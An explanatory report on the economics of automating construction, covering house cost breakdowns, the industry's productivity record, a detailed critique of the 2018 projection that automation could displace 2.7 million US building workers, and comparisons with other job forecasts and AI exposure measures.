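# The economics of highly automated construction: costs, jobs and the structure of the industry

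## How construction work, costs and firms are organised today

Construction is the industry that builds, alters and repairs houses, offices, factories, roads and other structures. People still do most of its physical work with hand and power tools, outdoors, on a site that the crew leaves for good when the job ends. Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before, and highly automated construction is a hypothetical industry in which machines do about half or more of the tasks that building workers do now. Forecasts of how such an industry would affect prices and jobs depend on what makes up a building's price, who does the work, and whether the industry has been getting better at doing it.

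### Four kinds of automation

Robots and self-driving machines take over individual tasks already done on site, such as laying bricks, drilling ceilings or moving earth. The building and the order in which the trades arrive stay largely the same.

In factory production, a plant makes panels, rooms or whole homes, and lorries carry them to the site for assembly. The plant may use no robots, so prefabrication is not always a form of automation. The method has spread slowly, partly because shipping and joining the parts adds costs, as Potter (2025) points out in *Labor Productivity in Construction*.

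In 3D printing, a computer-guided nozzle builds walls from layers of concrete or a similar material. Other crews still have to add most of the rest, including the wiring, pipes, windows and finishes.

Design and management software handles office work such as drawings, estimates, schedules and purchasing. It does not directly reduce site labour, though better plans may save crews some waiting and rework.

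These kinds of automation overlap (a factory can buy robots, and a 3D printer is a kind of robot), but they affect different parts of the cost of building. A claim that "automation" will cut building costs by some percentage means little unless we know which kind the forecaster means.

### Where the price of a new house goes

The US National Association of Home Builders (NAHB) periodically asks its members to break down the price of a typical new single-family home. The latest breakdown, *Cost of Constructing a Home-2024* (Lynch, 2025), averages the answers of 41 builders.

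| From land to sale | Average amount | Share of price |
|---|---|---|
| Finished lot (land ready to build on) | $91,057 | 13.7% |
| Construction | $428,215 | 64.4% |
| Financing | $10,220 | 1.5% |
| Overhead and general expenses | $38,248 | 5.7% |
| Marketing | $5,633 | 0.8% |
| Sales commission | $18,955 | 2.8% |
| Builder's profit before tax | $72,971 | 11.0% |
| Sale price | $665,298 | 100% |

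The survey's sample is small, with only 41 builders from 4,000 questionnaires. It also gives a small builder of expensive houses as much weight as a large builder of cheap ones, which makes its dollar amounts high. The Census Bureau's average price for a new home was lower, at about $485,000 in November 2024. The shares are probably a better guide than the dollar amounts, but they also change over time. Construction made up only 48.1% of the price in 2007, near the end of the housing boom, and 60.8% in 2022.

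The construction cost of a house is spread across many trades. Interior finishes account for 24.1% of it, plumbing, wiring, heating and cooling systems for 19.2%, framing for 16.6%, exterior finishes for 13.4%, foundations for 10.5%, and site work, including permits and fees, for 7.6%. Most of the rest goes on landscaping, driveways and other final work. Each figure includes both labour and materials. Drywall (plasterboard) costs about $14,000 including the boards, or 2% of the sale price, so a robot that installed it perfectly at no cost would still cut the price by less than 2%, because the boards would still have to be bought. A printer that makes walls competes with part of the framing and perhaps the exterior wall finish. In total, framing and exterior wall finish make up about 14% of the sale price. Architects and engineers receive 1.5% of construction cost, so design software can save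 little if it reduces only their fees.

Potter, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts construction at around 60% of the price of a new single-family home, and labour at around half of construction cost. Labour is therefore about 30% of the price, or 32% with Lynch's newer figure for construction's share. Automating all of this labour would cut the price of a new house by roughly 30% at most, and only if the machines cost nothing and buyers got the whole saving. Automating half of it would save about 15%, before subtracting the cost of the machines.

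Even this ceiling may be too high, because it depends on what one counts as labour. *Labor and Material Requirements for Construction of Private Single-family Houses* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1972) draws on government agents' visits to more than 4,200 contractors who had worked on 250 houses. On-site wages were 20.4% of the cost of a house excluding land, and benefits were another 2.7%. Materials were 43.4%, and most of the rest was overhead, profit, financing and selling expenses. For the construction sector as a whole, *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) puts labour at 41.9% of revenue in the late 2010s, up from 33.6% in the early 1950s. Potter divides costs only into labour and materials, so the labour half presumably includes some of the subcontractors' overhead and profit. A robot saves wages, but it does not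 obviously save overhead such as a plumbing firm's insurance and vans.

Automation can do little about some other costs. Builders' material costs for the same house rose by a median of 6.7% in the year to July 2026, according to NAHB's *Cost of Materials Rises, Especially for Smaller Builders* (2026). NAHB (2026) also attributes $131,734 of the average new-home price of $499,500 to regulation affecting the lot and the construction. The association lobbies on these rules, and the Congressional Research Service's *Housing Supply* (2026) notes that there is no official figure to compare with such estimates.

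Costs divide differently for roads and commercial buildings than for houses, though the best like-for-like comparison is half a century old. Single-family houses had the lowest on-site wage share of any type of construction that the Bureau of Labor Statistics studied. The share was 25.6% for federally aided highways in 1970 and 29.0% for federal office buildings in 1959. Equipment shares differed more sharply, at about 11% of highway costs in 1964 but under 1% of the cost of a house in 1969. Road builders already used machines for much of their heavy work, yet on-site wages were still about a quarter of the cost. These shares will have shifted since, so they are better evidence of how the types of construction rank than of today's levels.

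### Who does the work

Construction makes up around 4.5% of US GDP, compared with around 9.5% for manufacturing. Housing accounts for about 42% of construction spending, and new single-family homes for about 20%. The industry has roughly eight million payroll employees, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes almost 20% of the industry's labour to self-employed proprietors and partners. Employment in residential building fell by about 465,000 between April 2006 and January 2011, and the Congressional Research Service finds that it has still not regained its 2006 level.

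Construction firms have long been small. Today, those with any employees have roughly ten on average. In 1967 the Census Bureau counted almost 800,000 construction establishments with a little over 4 million workers, or about five each. Half of the establishments took in less than $25,000 a year, while fewer than 1% took in more than 38% of all receipts.

A client usually hires a general contractor to deliver the whole job, and the contractor hires subcontractors for separate trades such as concrete, framing, electrical work and roofing. Housebuilders that build for sale organise their own projects in much the same way. For a 1969 survey, government agents had to visit an average of 17 contractors per house. General contractors' own crews worked 31% of on-site hours that year, down from 46% in 1962, as the contractors handed carpentry to specialists and kept coordination, financing and purchasing.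 By 2012 subcontractors supplied 44.2% of labour hours in single-family construction and 74.5% in apartment construction, according to ENR's *Productivity gains found in new data*, a trade-press account of government research.

This matters for automation because the firm that buys a machine may not be the firm that gains from it. If a robot speeds up the drywall crew, the drywall subcontractor saves money first. The general contractor benefits only when the subcontractor bids lower or the whole schedule shortens, and the schedule may not shorten if the painter can't start earlier. Potter adds that subcontractors often work from fairly sparse drawings and fill the gaps with shared habits and experience. A new method disrupts those habits, so someone has to pay for extra design work and training, and someone has to carry the risk that the job runs far over budget.

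### The productivity record

Labour productivity is output per hour worked or per worker. In most industries it rises over time, which is the main reason goods become cheaper relative to wages. In American construction it rose through the 1950s and well into the 1960s, then fell. Goolsbee and Syverson, economists at the University of Chicago, calculate that value added (revenue minus purchased inputs, adjusted for inflation) per worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Yeh (2025), in *Five Decades of Decline*, puts the fall at more than 30%.

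Potter cites a longer comparison from the McKinsey Global Institute, covering 1947 to 2010. Over that period, value added per hour rose by a factor of 16.1 in farming, 8.6 in manufacturing and 1.1 in construction.

Construction's measured productivity fell even though firms invested in equipment. Goolsbee and Syverson found that the industry's capital stock grew 7.8-fold between 1950 and 2020, compared with 6.5-fold for the whole economy, and that capital per worker also rose slightly faster than elsewhere. This is evidence against blaming the fall on a lack of investment, but it does not rule out large gains from much better machines.

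The problem is not limited to the United States. Construction productivity fell in 16 of 29 countries with data for 1996 to 2019. Across all 29, it grew by an average of 0.4% a year, compared with 1.6% for their economies overall.

Labour hours offer a more concrete check. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 85 on-site hours per 100 square feet of house in 1962 and 82 in 1969. Potter cites modern estimates of about 86.5. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the 1962 survey covered only houses approved under two federal mortgage programmes, and the modern figure comes from estimating guides, the reference books that contractors use to price jobs. Houses now also have more bathrooms and better insulation, and must meet stricter wind and earthquake rules. Still, one would expect sixty years of nail guns and ready-made roof trusses to have noticeably reduced the total. Hours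 varied far more among builders in 1969 than the overall figure has changed since. Builders of 200 or more houses a year used 51 hours per 100 square feet, while builders of fewer than 50 used 91.

### How far measurement explains the record

Hours are fairly easy to count, but output is hard to measure. Statisticians know roughly how much buyers spent on buildings, and they divide that by a price index, or deflator, to estimate how much was built. If spending and the index both double over some period while hours stay the same, measured productivity doesn't change. But if the price of an identical house rose by only 60%, and the rest of the increase in spending paid for better houses, then real output rose by a quarter, which the statistics don't show.

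Nearly all of the decline in American construction productivity depends on the construction deflator. After 1970 this deflator rose by 5.47% a year, while the economy-wide deflator rose by 3.37%. When Goolsbee and Syverson substituted the economy-wide deflator, construction productivity grew throughout and almost kept pace with the rest of the economy. They add that this does not prove the construction deflator wrong. Construction prices may really have risen faster than other prices, as one would expect if productivity fell.

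In *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*, Federal Reserve economists Garcia and Molloy (2025) examined whether measurement error could explain the sector's weak productivity growth. The Census Bureau's price index for new single-family houses, which affects nearly half of measured construction output, adjusts for floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and several other features, but not for worktops, window quality or the durability of materials. Garcia and Molloy used a commercial cost guide to price eight fixed types of house, holding many more details constant. The average cost rose by 3.2% a year from 1987 to 2019, the same rate as the official index. Even the deliberately generous assumption that every new house was low quality in the 1980s and high quality in the 2010s accounted for only about 0.6 percentage points a year. They estimate that unmeasured quality affects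 productivity growth in the whole sector by at most 0.5 points a year. Official productivity growth in construction averaged slightly below zero over the period, while every other major industry averaged at least 1%, so construction would still rank last after the largest correction they can justify.

Some price indices have a cruder fault. They track the cost of inputs, such as a fixed bundle of labour, steel, cement and timber, and so assume that the bundle always yields the same amount of building. The figures therefore miss any gains from using the same inputs more efficiently.

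Changes in what the industry builds also distort the averages. Civil engineering uses more machinery and less labour than housebuilding, so average productivity drops when workers move from roads to houses, even if nobody becomes less efficient. Potter cites research by the economist Steven Allen, who attributed most of the measured fall between 1968 and 1978 to such a shift. Renovation similarly distorts the number of new homes built per residential building worker, because people who refit kitchens count as workers but add no new homes. Renovation's share of residential spending has roughly doubled since 1970, to nearly half.

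Some evidence points to progress. ENR reported that government researchers, using deflators built for particular types of building, found productivity growth of 1.1% a year in single-family construction from 1987 to 2016 and 3.7% in apartment construction, but none in highways from 2002 to 2016. Apartments may well be a real exception to the general record. Evidence on individual tasks conflicts. One study of 200 tasks found an average gain of 31% between 1976 and 1998, while Potter found no average improvement across 40.

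Stagnation across the sector as a whole is hard to dismiss, though, because it also appears in measures that use no price index. Between 1990, when separate employment figures begin, and 2020, the number of single-family houses completed per worker fell from 2.63 a year in the first five years to 2.35 in the last five. Houses also grew larger, so the square feet completed per worker rose by about 0.5% a year, a quarter of the rate in the wider economy. Physical counts can also show improvement when it happens. In *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, D’Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2026) traced homes built per worker back to 1900 and found a boom between 1940 and 1970, followed by a steep fall that they blame largely on local land-use rules.

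## The 2018 projection that automation could displace 2.7 million US construction workers

In January 2018 Jill Manzo, Frank Manzo IV and Robert Bruno asked what would happen if construction lost jobs to machines the way manufacturing had. They concluded that by 2057 automation could displace 2.7 million workers, or 49% of the US blue-collar construction workforce, and eliminate nearly 500,000 jobs in other industries. Their study, *The Potential Economic Consequences of a Highly Automated Construction Industry*, came from the Midwest Economic Policy Institute (MEPI), a regional research group, and the University of Illinois's Project for Middle Class Renewal.

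The researchers presented the 2.7 million figure as a "thought experiment", not a forecast. That phrase comes from their press release, which trade sites reprinted in pieces such as ForConstructionPros' *STUDY*. The university's Labor Education Program likewise describes the work as a "theoretical assessment". Most people who repeat the number leave this out. The number comes from a short multiplication that is easy to reproduce from the published figures.

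### From task shares to 2.7 million jobs

ConstructConnect, a construction data company, set out the method. The authors took the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment figures for a handful of skilled trades and assumed that employment in each would grow by 6.5% a decade until 2057. They then multiplied each trade's projected employment by its automation potential, the share of its tasks that existing technology could do, using estimates from the McKinsey Global Institute. For each trade:

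jobs displaced in 2057 = jobs at the start × 1.065⁴ × automation potential

Growth of 6.5% per decade compounds to 28.6% over four decades. The automation potentials vary widely by trade. ENR's *Trainers Sharpen Worker Skills for Automation* lists 31% for roofers, 35% for labourers, 42% for electricians, 50% for plumbers and carpenters, 88% for operating engineers (who run excavators, bulldozers and other heavy machines), 90% for painters and roughly 90% for cement masons.

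The British trade magazine Construction Management gives the unrounded total, 2.677 million jobs, and the losses in the four trades that would lose the most. The employment projected for each of these trades in 2057 must be its loss divided by its automation potential. Removing the projected growth from that figure gives the employment used as the starting point.

| Trade | Automation potential | Jobs displaced by 2057 | Implied jobs in 2057 without automation | Implied jobs at the start |
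|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenters | 50% | 435,000 | 870,000 | 680,000 |
| Labourers | 35% | 411,000 | 1,170,000 | 910,000 |
| Operating engineers | 88% | 404,000 | 460,000 | 360,000 |
| Electricians | 42% | 328,000 | 780,000 | 610,000 |
| All trades studied | 49% | 2,677,000 | 5,460,000 | 4,250,000 |

Labourers lose almost as many jobs as carpenters despite a much lower score, simply because there are so many of them.

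In the rebuilt figures, the 49% is the difference between projected employment in 2057 with and without automation. About 2.8 million jobs would remain in these trades, 34% fewer than the 4.25 million at the start. Some 600,000 of the "displaced" jobs did not exist in 2018 and would only have been created by the assumed growth. A 34% fall over forty years is about 1% a year. That would still be a serious contraction, but it is quite different from half of today's building workers losing their jobs, which is how many readers will have understood the headline.

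The growth rate is also a weak point, because construction employment moves in booms and slumps, and nobody can predict with much confidence how many carpenters the country would need in 2057, even without automation. With no growth, the same method gives 2.1 million displaced workers instead of 2.7 million. The automation potentials matter more because they determine whether a trade loses a third of its jobs or nine-tenths.

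### How McKinsey scored the tasks

The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, published its estimates in *A Future That Works* in January 2017. Its analysts divided about 800 occupations into more than 2,000 work activities. They judged the level of performance each activity required on 18 capabilities, such as recognising objects, understanding language, handling things with fine control and moving around. They counted an activity as automatable if machines had already demonstrated the required level on every capability it needed. They then weighted the activities by the time workers spend on them.

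Suppose a painter spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on activities that pass this test, such as preparing and coating surfaces. The painter's automation potential is then 90%. The painter might spend the other four hours agreeing colours with a client or working out how to reach an awkward stairwell.

On this measure, about half of the time that people around the world spent on paid work was automatable in 2017, but fewer than 5% of occupations were fully automatable. These figures cover only technical feasibility. McKinsey used separate scenarios to account for other factors that affect whether firms automate, including the cost of machines, wages and regulation. In its middle scenario, machines would be doing half of 2017's work activities by about 2055, though this could happen twenty years earlier or later. MEPI's choice of 2057 is therefore plausible, but MEPI turned a measure of what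 machines could do into a count of jobs for each trade, and McKinsey's timing estimate was for work as a whole.

Some evidence casts doubt on the scores for individual trades. McKinsey's own analysis found that predictable physical work, such as packing on an assembly line, was 81% automatable, compared with 26% for physical work in unpredictable surroundings. Much construction seems to belong in the latter group. A painter in an occupied house has to work around furniture, old plaster and the people living there, so a score of 90% seems to fit a factory paint line better. Although his company, Construction Robotics, sells a bricklaying robot, Zak Podkaminer told ENR that construction jobs generally have too many variables for robots, which do best at repetitive tasks.

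The scores could also be too low. They describe technology as it stood in 2017, but the 2018 study applied them unchanged to 2057. Scores made today would surely be higher, and scores made in 2057 higher still. Most of the study's other simplifications raise the estimate, but this one lowers it, so 2.7 million is not a strict upper limit.

### From lost jobs to lost income

The study also estimates how displacement would affect workers' pay. It found that 2.6 million people moved from construction into other jobs between 2010 and 2017, and that their wages fell by an average of 32%. It assumes that the same would happen to everyone displaced by 2057.

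The 2.677 million displaced jobs would have paid $127.5 billion a year in 2018 dollars, or about $47,600 each. If every displaced worker found another job at 32% less pay, they would lose 0.32 × $127.5 billion, or $40.8 billion a year, which matches the $41 billion in the press release. That is about $15,200 per worker. Some press accounts give only the $127.5 billion, which is the pay that would disappear from construction. It overstates the loss to workers roughly threefold, because under the study's assumption they would earn about $87 billion elsewhere.

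Sources disagree about what a third figure, $31.5 billion, measures. Construction Management reports it as a yearly fall in consumer demand, while Construction Dive reports it as a reduction in labour costs. The arithmetic supports Construction Management. Employers who no longer paid 2.677 million workers would save $127.5 billion in wages, whereas $31.5 billion would come to less than $12,000 per worker. The $31.5 billion is also 77% of the $40.8 billion pay loss, which is about how much one would expect households to cut their spending after losing income, with lower taxes and savings absorbing the rest.

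To get from lower spending to lost jobs elsewhere, the authors used IMPLAN, a commercial input-output model of the US economy. An input-output model is built on a table of what each industry buys from every other industry. Let A be that table, with each entry giving the dollars of one industry's product needed to make a dollar of another's. Let d be final demand, meaning what households, governments and other final buyers purchase. Total output x must cover both what industries use up and what final buyers want:

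x = Ax + d, and therefore x = (I − A)⁻¹d

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. If final demand falls, the equation gives the fall in every industry's output, and multiplying by each industry's jobs per dollar of output gives the jobs lost. The model can also treat households as another industry, one that sells labour and buys goods, so that it captures the effect of laid-off workers spending less.

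If former building workers spend $100 less in restaurants, the restaurants might buy $30 less food and pay $35 less in wages (these amounts are invented). Farms, wholesalers and waiters then cut their own purchases, and each round of cuts is smaller than the one before. Adding up rounds like these across the economy gave the 2018 projection's estimate of 498,000 lost jobs outside construction, or about one for every five displaced building workers.

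IMPLAN played no part in the 2.7 million itself, although Construction Management's account implies that it did.

The 498,000 figure is the least convincing in the study. This kind of input-output model holds prices and production methods fixed and does not allow for laid-off waiters finding other work. These assumptions may be acceptable for the year after a factory closes, but they make little sense over four decades. Frank Manzo effectively conceded this in an interview with Construction Dive when he noted that the United States had lost about 6 million manufacturing jobs while the whole economy had added 50 million.

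The estimate also leaves out what happens to the $127.5 billion that contractors would no longer pay in wages. That money would go to machine makers and their workers, to the contractors' owners as profit, or to clients as lower prices, and all of them would spend some of it. The study's assumptions imply a larger economy, because the country would still get its buildings and the former building workers would be doing $87 billion worth of other work. The cost of the machines must be subtracted from that gain, but it would have to be very large to cancel it.

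In partial answer, Bruno told Construction Dive that large parts of capital's gains go to dividends, share buybacks, mergers and executive pay, which does little for the workforce. This is a reasonable point about who benefits, and total spending might fall somewhat, since well-off shareholders tend to spend less of each extra dollar than building workers do. But that would justify subtracting only part of the owners' spending from the calculation, not all of it.

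### Why an automatable task need not be a lost job

Multiplying employment by automation potential implies that if machines can do half of carpenters' tasks, they will displace half of the carpenters. This is unrealistic for a small crew, and most construction firms are small. Two roofers whose tasks are 31% automatable cannot become 1.4 roofers. The reasoning works better across a whole industry. If the amount of building stays the same and half of the hours disappear, firms will eventually need about half as many people, unless everyone works shorter weeks.

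The calculation fails mainly because automated construction still needs workers, and the 2.7 million figure leaves out the new work it creates. Jill Manzo herself told ENR that workers still have to oversee automated tasks such as operating heavy equipment. DWM's *Construction Automation Could Kill Millions of Jobs* (2018) describes a Baltimore factory, Blueprint Robotics, that could frame about 40 feet of wall in around 11 minutes. Robots there cut the openings for doors and windows, and a pneumatic gantry lifts the windows in and secures them. Carpenters then finish the fastening and fit the flashing, the strips that keep water out. A task score would count most of this work as automated, but the plant still needs carpenters on the line and people to program and repair the equipment.

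Frank Manzo told Construction Dive that there would be a need for human labour "as long as 100% of the task cannot be automated". This fits the study's arithmetic, in which even operating engineers keep 12% of their jobs, but it leaves open how many people would be needed, which is the number in dispute. If, for example, every ten jobs' worth of automated tasks required two people to run and maintain the machines, displacement would fall from 2.7 million to about 2.1 million. The study does not estimate this ratio.

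### Free machines and fixed demand

The calculation leaves out the price of machines. It counts a task as automated in 2057 if technology could do it in 2017, even if the robot costs more than the worker. At the study's pay figures, an employer saves about $47,600 a year for each job removed. The machine, its operator, its repairs and its transport between sites must together cost less than that, or the contractor has no reason to buy it. Cost probably matters most in trades where small firms do short, varied jobs, because an expensive machine would stand idle for much of the year.

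The 2018 projection assumed that firms would pay for automation because blue-collar labour's share of construction costs had fallen for decades, while the share going to capital, which includes machinery and other technology, had risen. This seems to conflict with Goolsbee and Syverson's finding that labour's share of the sector's revenue has risen since the early 1950s. The two could both be true if pay shifted from building workers to managers and office staff, because Goolsbee and Syverson count all labour. But decades of investment in equipment brought no lasting improvement in productivity, so more investment is not good evidence that machines are about to replace half of the crew.

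The 2018 report also relied on a comparison with manufacturing, citing a Ball State University estimate that automation and productivity gains caused 87% of factory job losses between 2000 and 2010. Other economists dispute that estimate.

If the machines do save money, construction should become cheaper and people should buy more of it. The study does not account for this extra demand. Automating half of the labour in a new house would cut its price by about 15% at best. If the same were true of all construction, and each 1% cut in price led people to buy 1% more, the industry would build about 15% more. By a rough calculation, the job loss would then shrink from 49% to about 41%, or from 2.7 million to 2.3 million.

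Extra demand from lower prices would reduce the projected displacement but probably not eliminate it. With 49% less labour in each building, the industry would have to build almost twice as much to keep all of its workers, and a 15% price cut is very unlikely to achieve that. Demand can also grow for other reasons. McKinsey, whose scores produced the 49%, argued in a later article that automation in construction was less likely to reduce job opportunities than to raise productivity, because the world needs so much new infrastructure and affordable housing. That argument is about future building needs in general, and the 2018 study already assumes some growth, so the disagreement is over whether 6.5% a decade is anywhere near enough.

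### Who the displaced workers would be

The 32% pay cut is an average for people who left construction between 2010 and 2017. Some lost their jobs early in that period, when housebuilders were still cutting jobs after the housing crash, and had to take whatever work they could find. Others left after the industry had begun hiring again, perhaps because of injuries, family moves or a dislike of the work. Neither group closely resembles workers whose trade is taken over by a machine. The average also can't show what the same people would have earned if they had stayed.

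The authors warned that automation might also reach the jobs that building workers have traditionally fallen back on, such as driving and catering. "Workers cannot keep moving on to the next industry," Frank Manzo said in the interview that Construction Management reported. If that is right, future workers who lose their jobs could face a cut of more than 32%.

Over forty years, few of the people counted in the 2.7 million would be laid off. Someone who was 25 in 2017 will be 65 in 2057, so nearly everyone in the original workforce will have retired or left by then. The study's own data include 2.6 million departures in about seven years, or some 370,000 a year. That is more than five times the 67,000 a year that would add up to 2.7 million by 2057. Contractors could often shrink their crews by hiring fewer apprentices. The loss would then fall largely on young people who would miss out on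 a well-paid trade that doesn't require a degree. Bruno seems to have had this in mind when he told Construction Dive that he was worried about the "pathways to construction".

Retirements would not cover the job losses in some trades, even if they would on average. The number of operating engineers would fall from about 360,000 to 55,000, or nearly 5% a year for forty years. The study gives no figures for the years between its start and end dates, and the yearly losses would be far steeper if the machines arrived in a rush after 2040. On timing, Frank Manzo said only that there would be no huge effects within five years, and that the next 20 or 40 years were the period to prepare for.

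## Other forecasts for construction jobs and how they have fared

Other forecasts range from the loss of two in five British construction jobs to the creation of 200 million worldwide. The forecasters disagree less about machines than this range suggests, because they counted different things and made very different assumptions about how much people will want to build.

### Forecasts of large losses

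Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford produced the best-known estimate in *The Future of Employment* (2013). With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model that linked these labels to nine features of the work, such as manual dexterity, cramped working positions, originality and persuasion. They used the model to estimate the probability that each of 702 US occupations would be automatable at an unspecified date, perhaps within a decade or two.

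Labourers scored 88%, which is the model's estimated probability that labouring belonged with the occupations the researchers had labelled automatable, not the share of labourers' jobs that machines would take. McKinsey's 2017 scores are shares of working time. The two methods agree on some trades and differ widely on others.

| Trade | Frey and Osborne: probability that the occupation is automatable | McKinsey: share of working time automatable |
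|---|---|---|
| Operating engineers | 95% | 88% |
| Cement masons | 94% | about 90% |
| Roofers | 90% | 31% |
| Labourers | 88% | 35% |
| Painters | 75% | 90% |
| Carpenters | 72% | 50% |
| Plumbers | 35% | 50% |
| Electricians | 15% | 42% |

Some of the disagreement is reasonable, because one score rates the occupation as a whole and the other measures how much of its work machines could do. An electrician may spend two-fifths of the week on work a machine could do. The occupation as a whole would then not be automatable, and both scores would be reasonable. It is harder to see how roofing could be almost certainly automatable as a whole when machines could do less than a third of the work, unless one expects the machines to improve a great deal. I would not put much weight on either score for a single trade.

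Frey and Osborne answered the objection that building sites are too irregular for machines by pointing to prefabrication. It moves the work into a factory, where machines don't have to cope with weather or awkward layouts. Their case for automating site work therefore depended partly on factory-built construction becoming more common.

In 2018, the accounting and consulting firm PwC forecast the effects of automation in the UK. According to Construction Management's *Report outlines construction’s vulnerability to automation*, PwC analysed the tasks and skills of more than 200,000 workers in 29 countries, including over 5,500 in the UK. It expected three waves. Algorithms would take over data analysis by the early 2020s, machines would then increasingly assist with clerical and other routine work, and autonomous machines would do physical work with little human input by the mid-2030s. About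 40% of construction jobs could be lost across the three waves, more than half of them in the last one.

PwC's 40% estimate depends heavily on when autonomous machines mature. If that third wave came in 2050 instead, fewer than 20% of construction jobs would be at risk by the mid-2030s. PwC also expected automation to create enough new jobs to roughly offset the losses, because people would spend their higher incomes on other things. It expected those jobs to be in sectors that are harder to automate, so they would not necessarily help construction workers who lost theirs.

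In *Moving to Industry 4.0*, published in 2017, the British construction company and consultancy Mace had given a lower estimate, that technology could automate more than 600,000 UK construction jobs by 2040, roughly a quarter of the workforce at the time. Mace described the same 600,000 people as workers who could retrain for new roles, so it was not forecasting that the industry would shrink by that many. A large estimate also supported the company's campaign for changes to training and education.

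### Forecasts of growth

McKinsey expected construction employment to grow. In a 2019 article, it estimated that the world could have up to 200 million more construction jobs by 2030 if countries filled their infrastructure gaps and built more affordable housing. It accepted that machines would take over individual activities, but thought it unlikely that a company would replace a carpenter with a robot that did the whole job.

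This forecast differs from the 2018 projection mostly because the two make different assumptions about demand. The 2018 study assumed only modest growth in US construction employment, whereas McKinsey started from how much the world needs to build, much of it in Asia and Africa. Both could be right, since American contractors could employ fewer carpenters while Indian contractors employ many more.

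The 200 million figure is very hard to check against results, because it applies only if governments close the infrastructure and housing gaps. A need for housing creates construction jobs only when somebody pays for the houses. McKinsey warned that slower global growth would reduce infrastructure investment. The firm also advises clients on large construction projects, so it has a commercial interest in both the building boom and the automation.

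The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) makes less dramatic forecasts, over ten years. Metal Construction News reports that the 2024–34 edition projected an extra 360,500 jobs in the construction industry, a rise of 4.4%, compared with 3.1% for all non-farm payrolls. The projections for the occupations expected to add the most jobs cover people in other industries too:

| Occupation | Projected extra jobs, 2024–34 | Growth |
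|---|---|---|
| Construction labourers | 106,500 | 7.3% |
| Electricians | 77,400 | 9.5% |
| First-line supervisors of building trades and extraction workers | 49,000 | 5.3% |

Painting contractors had the slowest projected growth in the industry, at 0.7%, while builders of power and communication lines had the fastest, at 7.9%. An earlier edition projected that construction and extraction occupations would grow 5.6% from 2023 to 2033, ENR reported.

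The newest edition, BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026), projects that total US employment will grow by only 3.5% from 2025 to 2035. Solar panel installers are among the fastest-growing occupations, at 36.5%, but they and wind turbine technicians together would add fewer than 15,000 jobs. The agency expects AI to raise demand for electricity and data centres, which would create some construction work.

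These projections are weak evidence that robots won't affect jobs in the trades. BLS is generally conservative about adjusting for new technology, doing so, for example, when there is convincing evidence of a long-term structural change. Construction robots have hardly changed employment so far, so they presumably have little effect on the projections. The projections would not account for a sudden improvement in robots after 2030.

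### Exposure to software and exposure to robots

The McKinsey Global Institute now estimates that existing technology could in theory automate about 57% of US working hours (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025, *Agents, robots, and us*). Of this, 44 percentage points come from "agents", the report's term for machines that do non-physical work, and 13 from robots, which do physical work.

Physical work takes up 35% of all hours, and robots could do about 37% of it (13 of the 35 percentage points). Agents could do about 68% of non-physical work (44 of the 65 points). Predictable physical work topped the institute's list in 2017, but office work has moved up since then.

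Yee and colleagues also sort about 800 occupations by who or what could do most of the work. They give drywall, ceiling-tile and insulation installers as examples of workers who would do their jobs with the help of robots. But that group contains fewer than 1% of US workers, too few to include most building workers. Many of the other trades probably belong in the group that would stay mostly human, where about half of the hours go to physical work that current technology can't do. The estimates include technology that has only worked in a laboratory. Yee and colleagues stress that they are not forecasting job losses and that adoption may take decades.

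Another kind of study measures exposure to AI, which usually means how well an occupation's tasks match the abilities of language models, the software behind chatbots. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own measure, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. It combines five outside sources, three based on judgments about what AI could do and two on records of how people use the chatbots Claude and Copilot.

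BLS ranked all occupations within each source, from 0 for the least exposed to nearly 1 for the most. It then took each occupation's median rank across the three theoretical sources and, separately, across the two sources on use. A clustering algorithm grouped occupations with similar pairs of medians into four categories: low, moderate, high and very high.

Building workers rank near the bottom for exposure to AI. In *AI's Impact on Residential Construction Is Smaller Than You Might Think* (2026), the National Association of Home Builders rated 45 of 47 construction occupations as having low or moderate exposure, and none as having very high exposure. Carpenters, labourers, roofers and operating engineers are all in the low group. The other two occupations, construction managers and building inspectors, have high exposure, and their work involves more scheduling, documents and checking of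 rules. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* that plumbers are also near the bottom of several other exposure rankings.

NAHB's title is a fair description of software today, but it does not show that the trades are safe from automation. Two of the three theoretical sources behind the measure rate tasks by whether a language model could cut the time they take by at least half. A language model obviously could not do that for nailing shingles to a roof, and the rating would stay the same even if a cheap and reliable roofing robot went on sale. The clearest example of the problem is operating engineers, who have low exposure in the BLS data. Frey and Osborne, and also McKinsey, put them at or near the top for automation because they also considered machines that drive themselves.

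The categories are also relative, so roofers could stay in the low-exposure group even as AI took over more of their work, if it took over more of everyone else's too. The theoretical sources assume AI is no more capable than it was in mid-2023, and records of chatbot use miss most of the physical work on building sites. BLS warns that low exposure does not mean an occupation is safe from future technological change.

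Progress in software could still affect the trades indirectly, through robots. The newest robots run on models that combine vision, language and movement. These models can follow spoken instructions and learn by watching. An exposure score based on chatbots would reflect this progress late, if at all.

### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are meant to work in places designed for people, so in principle they could work in half-finished buildings. Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that more than a billion of them could be in use by 2050, mostly doing simple, repetitive work in industry and commerce. The bank sells research and other services to investors in the companies that would build the robots, so it stands to benefit if those investors are enthusiastic. Its forecast is also weak evidence about construction, because much of the work there is neither simple nor repetitive.

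McKinsey's consultants are more cautious, even though the firm earns money by helping companies automate. In a 2025 report summarised in Construction Briefing's *What useful jobs can robots perform on sites*, they rated general-purpose robots highly for picking up and placing objects on building sites, including heavy ones, but poorly for guiding small tools and handling flexible materials such as cables. Such a robot could carry plasterboard to a crew but could not wire a room. The consultants expected warehouses, light manufacturing, shops, farms and healthcare to adopt these robots sooner than construction.

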